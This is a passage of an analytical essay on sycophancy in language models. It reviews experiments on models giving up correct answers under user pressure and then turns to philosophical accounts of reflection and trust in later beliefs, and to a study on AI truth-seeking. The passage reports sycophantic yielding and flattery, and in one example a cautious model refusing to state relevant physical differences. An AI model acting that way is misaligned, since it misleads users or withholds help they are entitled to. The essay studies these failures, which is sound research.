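The Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they accepted good corrections. But the two rates come from different questions, and the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder.

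Yielding isn't necessarily a mistake. The models initially answered only 45% to 53% of the questions correctly, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. If a model is 0.60 sure of an answer to a question with two options, the ordinary objection lowers its confidence to 0.43 and justifies a switch. Ma and colleagues didn't measure confidence before the challenge, so we can't use their results to tell these cases from capitulation by a confident model.

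One proposal is that models should update equally readily whether the content comes as a note or as the user's claim. But a reference note is normally better testimony than a user's opinion, so some drop in updating is reasonable when the user is the source, unless the content is an argument the model can check for itself. For the mathematical problems, where the note was a worked solution, the drop was only 2 to 8 percentage points for three of the models, though it was 24 for Gemma. In fact verification, where the model had to trust the passage, the drop was 21 to 36 points. The larger drop where the model had to rely on trust roughly fits this criterion, but the pattern isn't consistent, since the Llama models reacted little to the change of source on obscure facts.

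Both of Ma and colleagues' definitions depend on which answer is correct, so a model that abandons a wrong answer merely because the user insists does not count as yielding. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that all the evidence they supplied supported the correct answer. A model that believed anything labelled as a reference note could therefore get a perfect updating score.

### How models weigh different sources

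Shapira and colleagues tested a wider range of sources on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a tempting wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer to the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a reference work or several independent sources. In another version, a lookup tool gave the model the wrong answer.

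Every kind of source changed some answers, but credible sources changed far more than the user did, and the user changed somewhat more than an uncredentialed third party. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave its accuracy as 90% than when it gave 50% or 20%. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that switched usually followed the source. Most models shifted nearly as much when a user reported a tool's result as when the tool returned it, although a user can misreport a result or invent one.

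So the models moved more when the support looked stronger. Whether they moved by the right amount is harder to say. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 0.90 to its own answer and 0.05 to the one the source names. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, these are the justified odds:

| Source's accuracy | Named answer : model's answer | Switch? |
|---|---|---|
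| 90% | 4.5 : 1 | Yes |
| 50% | 1 : 2 | No |
| 20% | 1 : 8 | No |

If half of the source's errors fall on this one tempting option, even the 90% accurate source only makes the two answers equally likely. The experiment deliberately used tempting options, so a source's stated accuracy isn't enough to determine whether a model should have switched.

The evidence of excessive updating is clearer in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. When a user endorsed a wrong answer without support, the answer's log odds rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 270. With four options and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, that update would be appropriate for users who are right about 99% of the time. Reliable sources multiplied the odds by about 660, which isn't much more given how much more reliable than the user they were supposed to be. Small models often give extreme probabilities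 to option letters, so these factors may exaggerate the change, but an unsupported opinion still seems to have had far too much influence.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

The easiest way for a model to avoid sycophancy is to ignore what others tell it. Shapira and colleagues tested for this with questions that the models had initially got wrong, which made up half of the total. In these, the user or a credible source endorsed the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. For credible sources, the figures were 27% and 98%.

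Opus 5 barely distinguished a credible source from a user's opinion, although it would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. Even if all its switches towards credible sources were on the questions it had got wrong, it would still have rejected the correct answer on 46% of those questions. Sonnet 5 had the opposite problem. Its rate of 98% means it also accepted nearly all the false answers from credible sources.

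One fair defense of Opus 5 is that when a user's prompt mentions a professor, the model has only the user's word that the professor exists. The same is true of other experts and textbooks, but not of results from a tool that the model called itself.

Prompts telling a model not to be sycophantic reduced its deference to credible sources as well as to users, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models. In Llama 3.1 8B, one such prompt also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57% to 36%.

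Training a model to resist pressure can also reduce its rational updating. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. This reduced Llama 3.1's yielding on fact verification by 32.9 percentage points, but the model's rational updating fell by about 50 points. For the two Llama models and Gemma, the training always reduced yielding, but in 9 of 12 combinations of model and dataset it also reduced at least one measure of updating. Some of these losses were only a few points. Qwen3, which had yielded least before training, yielded more on all four datasets afterward.

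When Ma and colleagues trained the models both to resist pressure and to update on reference notes, 7 of 16 combinations still failed to improve on both. The trade-off is common but evidently avoidable, since on obscure facts Llama 3.1 yielded to pressure 46.9 points less and updated on the notes 13.5 points more.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the cause of sycophancy inside two open models. They estimated which weights contributed most to sycophantic answers, protected those that mattered most for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the rest to zero, out of several billion weights in the model. Llama 3.1 8B then gave up correct answers under user pressure 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and its general abilities hardly changed. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

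But the pruned model also responded less to good corrections. The log odds of the correct answer rose by 2.86 instead of 6.14 when a reliable source gave it, and by 2.95 instead of 5.91 when the user did. Pruning made the model less responsive to both sources without making it better at distinguishing between them.

Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. So the two behaviours share some weights, but they may differ enough for a more precise intervention to work. Ma and colleagues also found a large overlap between the components involved in yielding and updating. Some overlap is to be expected, since both behaviours involve changing an answer after a second message.

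Bhalla and Gligorić report a more encouraging result. Their method makes a model reason through five questions before it answers, including what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most models' scores close to zero, whereas adding "Do not be sycophantic" sometimes made them worse. They then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 debate questions, with and without a paragraph of factual evidence. When the user leaned towards "yes", the model said "yes" 42% to 43% of the time without evidence, 57% to 59% with supporting evidence and 28% to 32% with opposing evidence. The pattern was similar when the user leaned towards "no".

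The model therefore resisted the user's stance and still responded to the content of the prompt. But all three conditions used the five questions, so the test doesn't show whether the method made the model less responsive to evidence than before. The test also covered only one model, which wrote the evidence itself.

### Seeking approval or overrating the user

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models seek approval. Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) expresses a simple version of this idea as a formula. With probability λ, the model repeats the user's view whatever its own information suggests, and otherwise it answers honestly. If its honest probability of giving the user's answer is p, the probability becomes

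$$\lambda + (1-\lambda)p$$

Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence correctly. The model is right to treat the user's assertion as information but gives it too much weight. This explains why other sources have the same effect, why a source's stated reliability matters, and why models usually side with a credible source against the user.

The two accounts predict different changes. Suppose λ is 0.2 in the first account, and the model multiplies the odds of the user's answer by 4 in the second.

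| Probability before the user's claim | Repeats the user 20% of the time | Multiplies the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

A model that overrates evidence should rarely accept an answer to which it assigns a very low probability, while a model that repeats the user will accept that answer about as often as any other. Comparing how often a model accepts plausible and implausible suggestions would help distinguish these two explanations, though not decisively, because λ can differ between questions. Shapira and colleagues used only the most plausible wrong option in their tests of frontier models.

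One experiment tested whether the audience affects how much a user's false claim shifts models' answers. In one condition, the models were told that the user would see their answer and could reply. In the other, they were told that only an independent grader would see it. The false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both. The models could distinguish the two conditions, since they could answer questions about the difference and used it in a separate game where the best move depended on whether the user would receive the response.

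This is good evidence against the idea that models agree because they expect a particular user to be pleased. But if training rewarded agreement often enough, a model might still agree out of habit, even when nobody is there to approve. Both conditions also included the statement that only factual correctness would affect the score. That may have reduced approval-seeking even when the user could see the answer, so the test can't show how much of it occurs in ordinary conversations.

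Other results from the same experiments are hard to explain by models giving evidence too much weight. Some prompts expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct than a stated belief is. Yet Qwen2.5 7B gave up correct answers 74% of the time in response to wishes, compared with 51% for statements of belief or doubt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were nearly equal, at 58% and 57%. The models may have given the answer that would please the user, or they may have treated the wish as an instruction about what to write.

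A prompt against sycophancy reduced Llama's rate from 58% to 4% when the user expressed a wish. When the user instead claimed to have a reason, for instance that "the relevant principle" pointed to the wrong option, without saying what the principle was, the rate fell only from 90% to 79%. Llama seems to have set wishes aside when told to, but still treated the mere mention of a reason as support.

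The accounts are compatible if one explains where the behaviour came from and the other how it works. Training that rewards agreement could teach a model to overrate what users tell it. I think this overrating explains more of the results when users make factual claims, but when they express wishes, the results suggest something closer to compliance. Flattery may be different again, since pruning the weights behind factual sycophancy didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive validation of their personal views.

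The right fix depends on why the model defers too much. A model that overrates users needs a better estimate of how often they are right, and should still lower its confidence from 0.90 to 0.82 when an ordinary user objects. A model that complies with users' wishes needs to stop treating those wishes as relevant to what is true. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise should get, because it depends on the stakes and on the model's intended role. The stakes can change how cautiously a model should act on an objection, but it is less clear that they should change how much the objection raises the model's estimate that it made an error.

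## Updates a model could endorse in advance

Another possible criterion is that an update is legitimate if the model would have trusted the resulting belief before the update happened. If asked beforehand, a language model would probably say that it should end up believing what it reads in a good textbook, but not whatever a stubborn user repeats most often.

### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known version of this idea in 1984. His reflection principle requires a person's credence in a claim A, on the supposition that their later credence in it will be r, to be r as well:

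$$Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r) = r$$

Let Cr₀ be the present credence and Cr₁ the later one. Suppose a customer is waiting to see whether the supplier's email comes, and she somehow learns that her credence in a late delivery will be 3/7 tomorrow (Cr₁ = 3/7). Only the email's arrival would lead her to that credence, so she can infer that the email will come and should adopt 3/7 today (Cr₀ = 3/7).

The martingale property follows when we average over the possible later credences:

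$$E[Cr_1(A)] = \sum_r r\,Cr_0(Cr_1(A)=r) = \sum_r Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r)\,Cr_0(Cr_1(A)=r) = Cr_0(A)$$

The second step uses the reflection principle to replace r, and the third adds up the probabilities of all the ways A can be true.

An example in *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that the martingale property doesn't imply reflection. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and thinking about it always moves them to 0.2 if it is true and to 0.8 if it is false. Their expected later credence is also 0.5, so the martingale property holds. But if they learned that their later credence would be 0.8, they should conclude that the claim is false. Reflection rules this case out, but a test for predictable drift, such as the Martingale Score, would not detect it.

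### Later beliefs that deserve no trust

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the reflection principle would be a mistake. In one of them, David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it before tomorrow, the principle requires you to be 99% confident today that you can fly.

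Forgetting causes similar trouble. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget this meal and remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. Their later credence that they ate spaghetti tonight will be 0.10, but their credence now, with the plate in front of them, should be close to 1.

In Patrick Maher's example of manipulation, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he can talk you into being certain that he does. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. So your credence in heads today, supposing that he will convince you of it, should be 0.95 rather than 1. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the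 Sirens' song would impair his judgment.

Expecting to change your mind isn't always an exception, though. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, with good reason. Some philosophers think she should keep her confidence until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs argues that if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now. This seems right, because the record of similar scientists is already evidence about her hypothesis.

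The exceptions also cast doubt on one of the arguments for Bayes' rule. Van Fraassen defended reflection with a series of bets like the one that guarantees a loss for people who don't plan to condition on their evidence. Before taking Christensen's drug, someone would accept a tenth of a cent for a ticket that pays $1 if they can fly. After taking it, they would buy an identical ticket for 99 cents, so they are certain to lose almost a dollar even though their beliefs before taking the drug are sensible.

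Briggs replies that a guaranteed loss can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. It is incoherent to believe both a claim and its negation, but a person who suspects that they hold such a pair of beliefs is only doubting themselves, and the suspicion may be correct. On this account, the person awaiting the drug loses money because they correctly expect to be irrational later, while someone who plans to depart from conditioning has a fault in their present plans.

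### Why reflection cannot define a legitimate update

Briggs repairs the principle by restricting it. Qualified Reflection requires people to trust their later credences only if they are certain that they will condition on what they learn and that what they learn will be true. It follows from the rules of probability, given idealising assumptions such as perfect knowledge of one's own credences.

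This makes reflection safe but useless as a definition. Under reflection, the legitimate updates are those the earlier self would trust. But the updates it should trust are those that come from conditioning on true evidence, which is what the criterion was supposed to explain. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes van Fraassen's principle as being about "learning or favorable epistemic changes", and "favorable" contains the same assumption.

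Other repairs don't remove the circularity. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) treats the future self as an advisor. When you fully defer to an advisor's judgment, you should believe what you expect they would believe if they also had your extra evidence. This handles the spaghetti case, because a later self given tonight's evidence would be sure of the meal. But it doesn't identify which future selves have good judgment, and nobody should defer to the one who has taken the drug.

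Briggs also has a rule for people who aren't certain that they will update properly. They should subtract the amount by which they expect the later credence to be too high:

$$Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r) = r - D_r$$

For Persi's victim, D is 0.05, which reduces a later credence of 1 to 0.95. But calculating D requires knowing how strongly the later evidence will really support the claim. If a model could calculate that, it would already have a standard for judging the update.

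### The value of free evidence

A way out is to ask whether the earlier self expects the later credence to be more accurate, without asking how the later self will form it. The drug that convinces people they can fly fails this test. Someone who puts the chance that they can fly at 0.001 expects a credence of 0.99 to have a Brier score of about 0.98, while they expect their current credence to score about 0.001 (lower is better).

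This approach grew out of a theorem about decisions. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who expects to condition on free evidence never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing. Suppose the customer can pay $30 for a backup delivery, and a late shipment without a backup would cost her $100. With a credence of 0.20 in a delay, she expects to lose $20 by waiting, so she doesn't buy the backup. If she checks for the email first, there is a 28% chance that it has come, which raises her expected loss from waiting to $43 and makes the backup worth buying. If there is no email, her expected loss from waiting is only $11. Her overall expected cost is then

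$$0.28 \times 30 + 0.72 \times 11.11 \approx 16.40$$

so checking is worth $3.60 to her. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to people who update on uncertain evidence by Jeffrey's rule.

Not everyone accepts the theorem as general advice. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it is rational to gather information before acting only when doing so is a way to make your act depend on the answer to a question. The customer's check meets this condition, since she will buy the backup only if the email has come. Her calculation also assumes that checking has no effect on the shipment.

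The most important assumption here is that she will condition on the evidence. If she panicked at the supplier's silence as well as at the email, she would buy the backup either way and pay $30, while her expected loss from not looking was only $20. So Good's theorem by itself doesn't remove the circularity.

### Trust in later beliefs

Good assumes proper updating and derives a preference for deciding later, whereas Dorst and colleagues use that preference as the test of deference. They say you defer to someone's credences, possibly those of your later self, if, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well using them as using your own present ones.

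They prove this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For any quantity and any threshold, if you suppose the later estimate is at or above the threshold, your own estimate should be at or above it too. It is also equivalent to expecting the later estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure, provided the measures cover estimates of quantities as well as credences in claims.

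In Persi's case, it matters that the update must do well on every measure. Before he speaks, your credence in heads is 0.5, which will get a Brier score of 0.25. Afterward you will be certain of whatever he reports and right 95% of the time, for a better expected score of 0.05. By the Brier score alone, you should welcome the change. But if he reports heads, you will be willing to risk $100 to win $1 on heads, a bet with an expected loss of about $4. The change therefore fails Total Trust, because if you learned now that you would become certain of heads, your credence in heads should rise only to 0.95.

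*Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives an example of how trust can be weaker than reflection. In it, you think there is a 40% chance of rain tomorrow. Alice, a forecaster, always gives one of four probabilities. The table below shows what you believe about her, and the last column adds the average Brier score you should expect from each forecast.

| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains | Expected Brier score |
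|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | 0.2125 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | 0 |

If you weight the scores by how often Alice gives each forecast, you expect her to score about 0.146, while your own forecast of 40% would score 0.240. You would do better to let her decide whether you should bet on rain, whatever the stakes. But when she says 75%, you should believe 70% rather than simply copy her. Adjusting her forecasts this way would lower the expected score slightly further, to 0.145.

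The same example applies to a model if its credence after reasoning replaces Alice's and its credence before reasoning replaces yours. The later credence averages about 0.417, a predictable upward drift from 0.40. This drift violates both reflection and the martingale property, but before reasoning, the model should still prefer the later credence to its current one. Predictable drift shows that an update could be improved, even if it is already a large improvement.

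Trust and reflection differ here because the trust covers only rain. If it covered every question, and Alice were certain of her own credences, trusting her would require reflecting her. But people are often uncertain about their own credences, and Dorst argues in *Evidence* that evidence must sometimes leave us unsure what it supports. This uncertainty makes strict reflection impossible. If a forecaster is only 70% sure which credences are hers, you should be 100% sure once you suppose that they are hers, so you can't share all her opinions. A language model's stated confidence often disagrees with its token probabilities, so a principle that allows this kind of uncertainty seems more suitable for models.

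Appealing to trust removes part of the circularity, because we can define being closer to the truth without mentioning proper updating. But Total Trust, like the accuracy argument for Bayes' rule, uses your own probabilities, so you could satisfy it perfectly while being wrong about how often Alice is right. Someone who thinks geologists are frauds will expect a geology course to make their beliefs less accurate, so they won't endorse what it teaches them.

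The test can also approve changes that give the model no reason for its new belief. If a model trusts its developer's knowledge of baking, it should expect to become more accurate when the developer edits the correct oven temperature into its weights. The edit would be worth having, even though the model would have processed no evidence to justify the new belief.

### Who can stand in for the earlier self

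Before reading an argument, a person can consider whether to trust any change in belief it produces, and remember that judgment afterward. A language model without lasting memory usually has no such earlier judgment to remember. The model before it receives the context, its developer or its user could make the judgment instead.

A researcher can consult the model without the conversation's context by opening a new session, even after the conversation is over. Suppose a model's confidence in an answer fell from 0.90 to 0.36 after one user objected four times without giving a reason. The researcher could describe this sequence in a new session and ask how likely the answer is to be right. If the model replies 0.82, it doesn't endorse the fall to 0.36. But the new session uses the same weights, so a model that overrates users may do so there too, and it may wrongly describe how it behaves under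 pressure.

A model in the middle of a conversation also can't be sure that its context is authentic. Frank Arntzenius described a traveler who goes to Shangri-La through the mountains, knowing that if he had gone by sea, his guides would have replaced his memories with mountain ones. He is certain that he sees the mountains while he is looking at them, but once he arrives, he is only 50% confident that he saw them. Similarly, a model that knows others can edit its context may come to doubt a search result that it really did retrieve. The doubt can be reasonable given what the model can tell by then, even though an observer with the complete record would reject it.

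A developer can check whether a model's answers were right. In the earlier example, ordinary users objected to 33 answers that the model held with 0.90 confidence, and 27 of those answers were right. Credences of 0.82 in those answers would have a Brier score of about 0.15, while credences of 0.36 would have a worse score of about 0.36. A developer with records like these can reject the drop to 0.36 without relying on the model's opinion of itself. But developers also want people to enjoy their products, so they may tolerate updates that please users.

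Users must decide whether to act on a model's conclusions, and Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of that same decision. A user can instruct the model at the start not to update later merely because the user insists, much as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. But users usually know little about how a model reaches its conclusions, and a user who distrusts a good source would refuse to endorse updates based on it.

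For factual questions, the developer's records of a model's accuracy seem the best basis for trust, because they can correct mistaken expectations. But if trust rests on those records, the model's reliability justifies the update, and its earlier self's endorsement adds little.

### When to challenge what training taught

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program for AI safety research, centers on the problem of an earlier self with a bad prior. Its example is LatGPT, an imagined chatbot from 1543 that learned mostly from church texts. A user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes around the Sun. LatGPT would be dishonest if it thought Copernicus was probably right but said no to avoid angering a clergyman. It could also honestly answer no because the Pope disagrees. A truth-seeking LatGPT would reason that astronomical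 observations are a better guide than the Pope, and that the theory should be judged by its future predictions.

The study defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs that training gave it. A model shouldn't always do this, and the obvious condition is that the change should lead towards the truth. But according to the study, the usual accounts of truth, such as predictive power or agreement with fundamental reality, are hard to measure outside fields like mathematics. Requiring the model to endorse the change in advance doesn't help LatGPT much either. If it starts out trusting the Pope above all other sources, it will expect following the astronomers to make it less accurate.

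The study therefore lists seven failures of truth-seeking and tries to measure each one.

| Failure | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | Ratings by a language model judge |
| Giving too much weight to what people find acceptable | Ratings by the same kind of judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | Ratings by the same kind of judge |
| Confirmation bias | How well the prior predicts the update |
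| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether a user's early support for a false answer makes the model overlook opposing points |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model can predict an answer from answers to other questions |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches |

The second failure can hurt the people a cautious model is meant to protect. For example, a model asked to design a sport in which men and women would do equally well might refuse to name the physical differences the design has to account for.

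The researchers considered six of the measures promising. On a set of difficult conceptual questions, the best judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.595 after the researchers calibrated the judge on three examples. The measure of vague claims failed. It did not correlate with a model's rank on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, while the consistency measure correlated strongly with that rank. But votes show what people like, which may include the acceptable answers and common wisdom that the researchers count as failures. A model can also be consistent and still wrong, as LatGPT would be if all its beliefs about the heavens fitted church doctrine.

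When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training had no effect or made the model worse about half the time. Only two combinations showed significant transfer: training for consistency on conceptual questions also reduced confusion, and training for accuracy in forecasting also improved consistency. The researchers also found no correlation between how accurate a system prompt made models at forecasting events and how accurate it made them at reviewing academic papers. They conclude that truth-seeking is a cluster of separate abilities, but present all these results as preliminary.

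Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When the reward for forecasting was based on the Brier score, one model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Fine-tuning the model to imitate example answers improved its forecasts less and made its calibration worse. Training on the Brier score also made the model somewhat less inclined to favour acceptable answers on other questions.

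The reward in this training changes the model's weights directly, so unlike paying a forecaster for accuracy, it doesn't depend on the model's interests. The training also lets outcomes correct a bad prior, so LatGPT could learn to rely on the astronomers if their predictions kept coming true.

The researchers used another reward for questions without known answers. They listed the considerations in a human-written answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. The reward did not penalize further points or a different conclusion. Training on it produced large improvements even on other subjects and measures, an exception to the general lack of transfer. It seemed to help models think of considerations without clearly improving their judgment. Combining it in sequence with training on the Brier score, which might have improved judgment too, worked poorly.

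### Questions that no outcome settles

Calculating a Brier score requires an outcome, and no event will ever show whether eating meat is wrong. If there are moral truths, a credence that eating meat is wrong can still be more or less accurate, though nobody can calculate its score. If there are none, moral accuracy has no obvious meaning, and some other standard has to replace it.

Even if there are moral truths, the earlier self has to use its present standards to estimate whether its later view will be more accurate. Briggs gives an example about religion that applies equally well to ethics. An agnostic is considering a university whose professors all hold that people may choose what to believe, and expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. The student should trust that later belief if the university would teach them to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, but not if it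 would corrupt their standards. No later event will show which description was correct, and a model that is about to read a lot of moral philosophy is in the same position.

Accuracy still matters for the factual parts of a moral question. Someone's view on eating meat may depend on whether fish feel pain, or on how many fewer animals farmers would raise if demand fell by a tenth. Researchers can score forecasts about the second. But there is little reason to expect a good forecaster to also weigh the animals' interests well, since forecasting skill didn't even carry over to reviewing papers.

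Some tests of a model's beliefs don't require knowing the correct answer. A model's moral credences shouldn't depend on how a question is worded or which side the user favours. They also shouldn't drift predictably, and He and colleagues could therefore use the Martingale Score to test for this on opinions from r/ChangeMyView. If a model expects a reading list to make it more confident that eating meat is wrong, whatever the arguments turn out to be, it should either raise its confidence now or distrust the list.

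A model with abhorrent views could pass all these tests. Suppose a model learned only from the writings of a society that practised slavery. Its approval of slavery might be stable, consistent and independent of what users wanted to hear. It also wouldn't endorse in advance a conversation it expected to turn it against slavery.

A model might endorse a method without knowing where the method leads. For example, a model that accepted slavery could agree that it should hear from the people a practice affects, and that it should check whether it would find an argument convincing if the roles were reversed. These methods could lead it to conclude that slavery is wrong, even though it would have rejected that conclusion beforehand. This is probably the most useful form of advance endorsement for moral questions, but it isn't neutral, since a committed defender of slavery could deny that the testimony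 of enslaved people counts.

Developers could instead train a model to give the moral answers that human raters prefer, but the model would also learn any prejudices the raters share. Rewarding a model for the considerations it covers, as in the experiment that took some of its questions from r/ChangeMyView, is more modest because it doesn't require the model to agree with anyone's conclusion. This can teach a model to consider more before it changes its mind about a moral question, but it doesn't teach it how much weight each consideration deserves.
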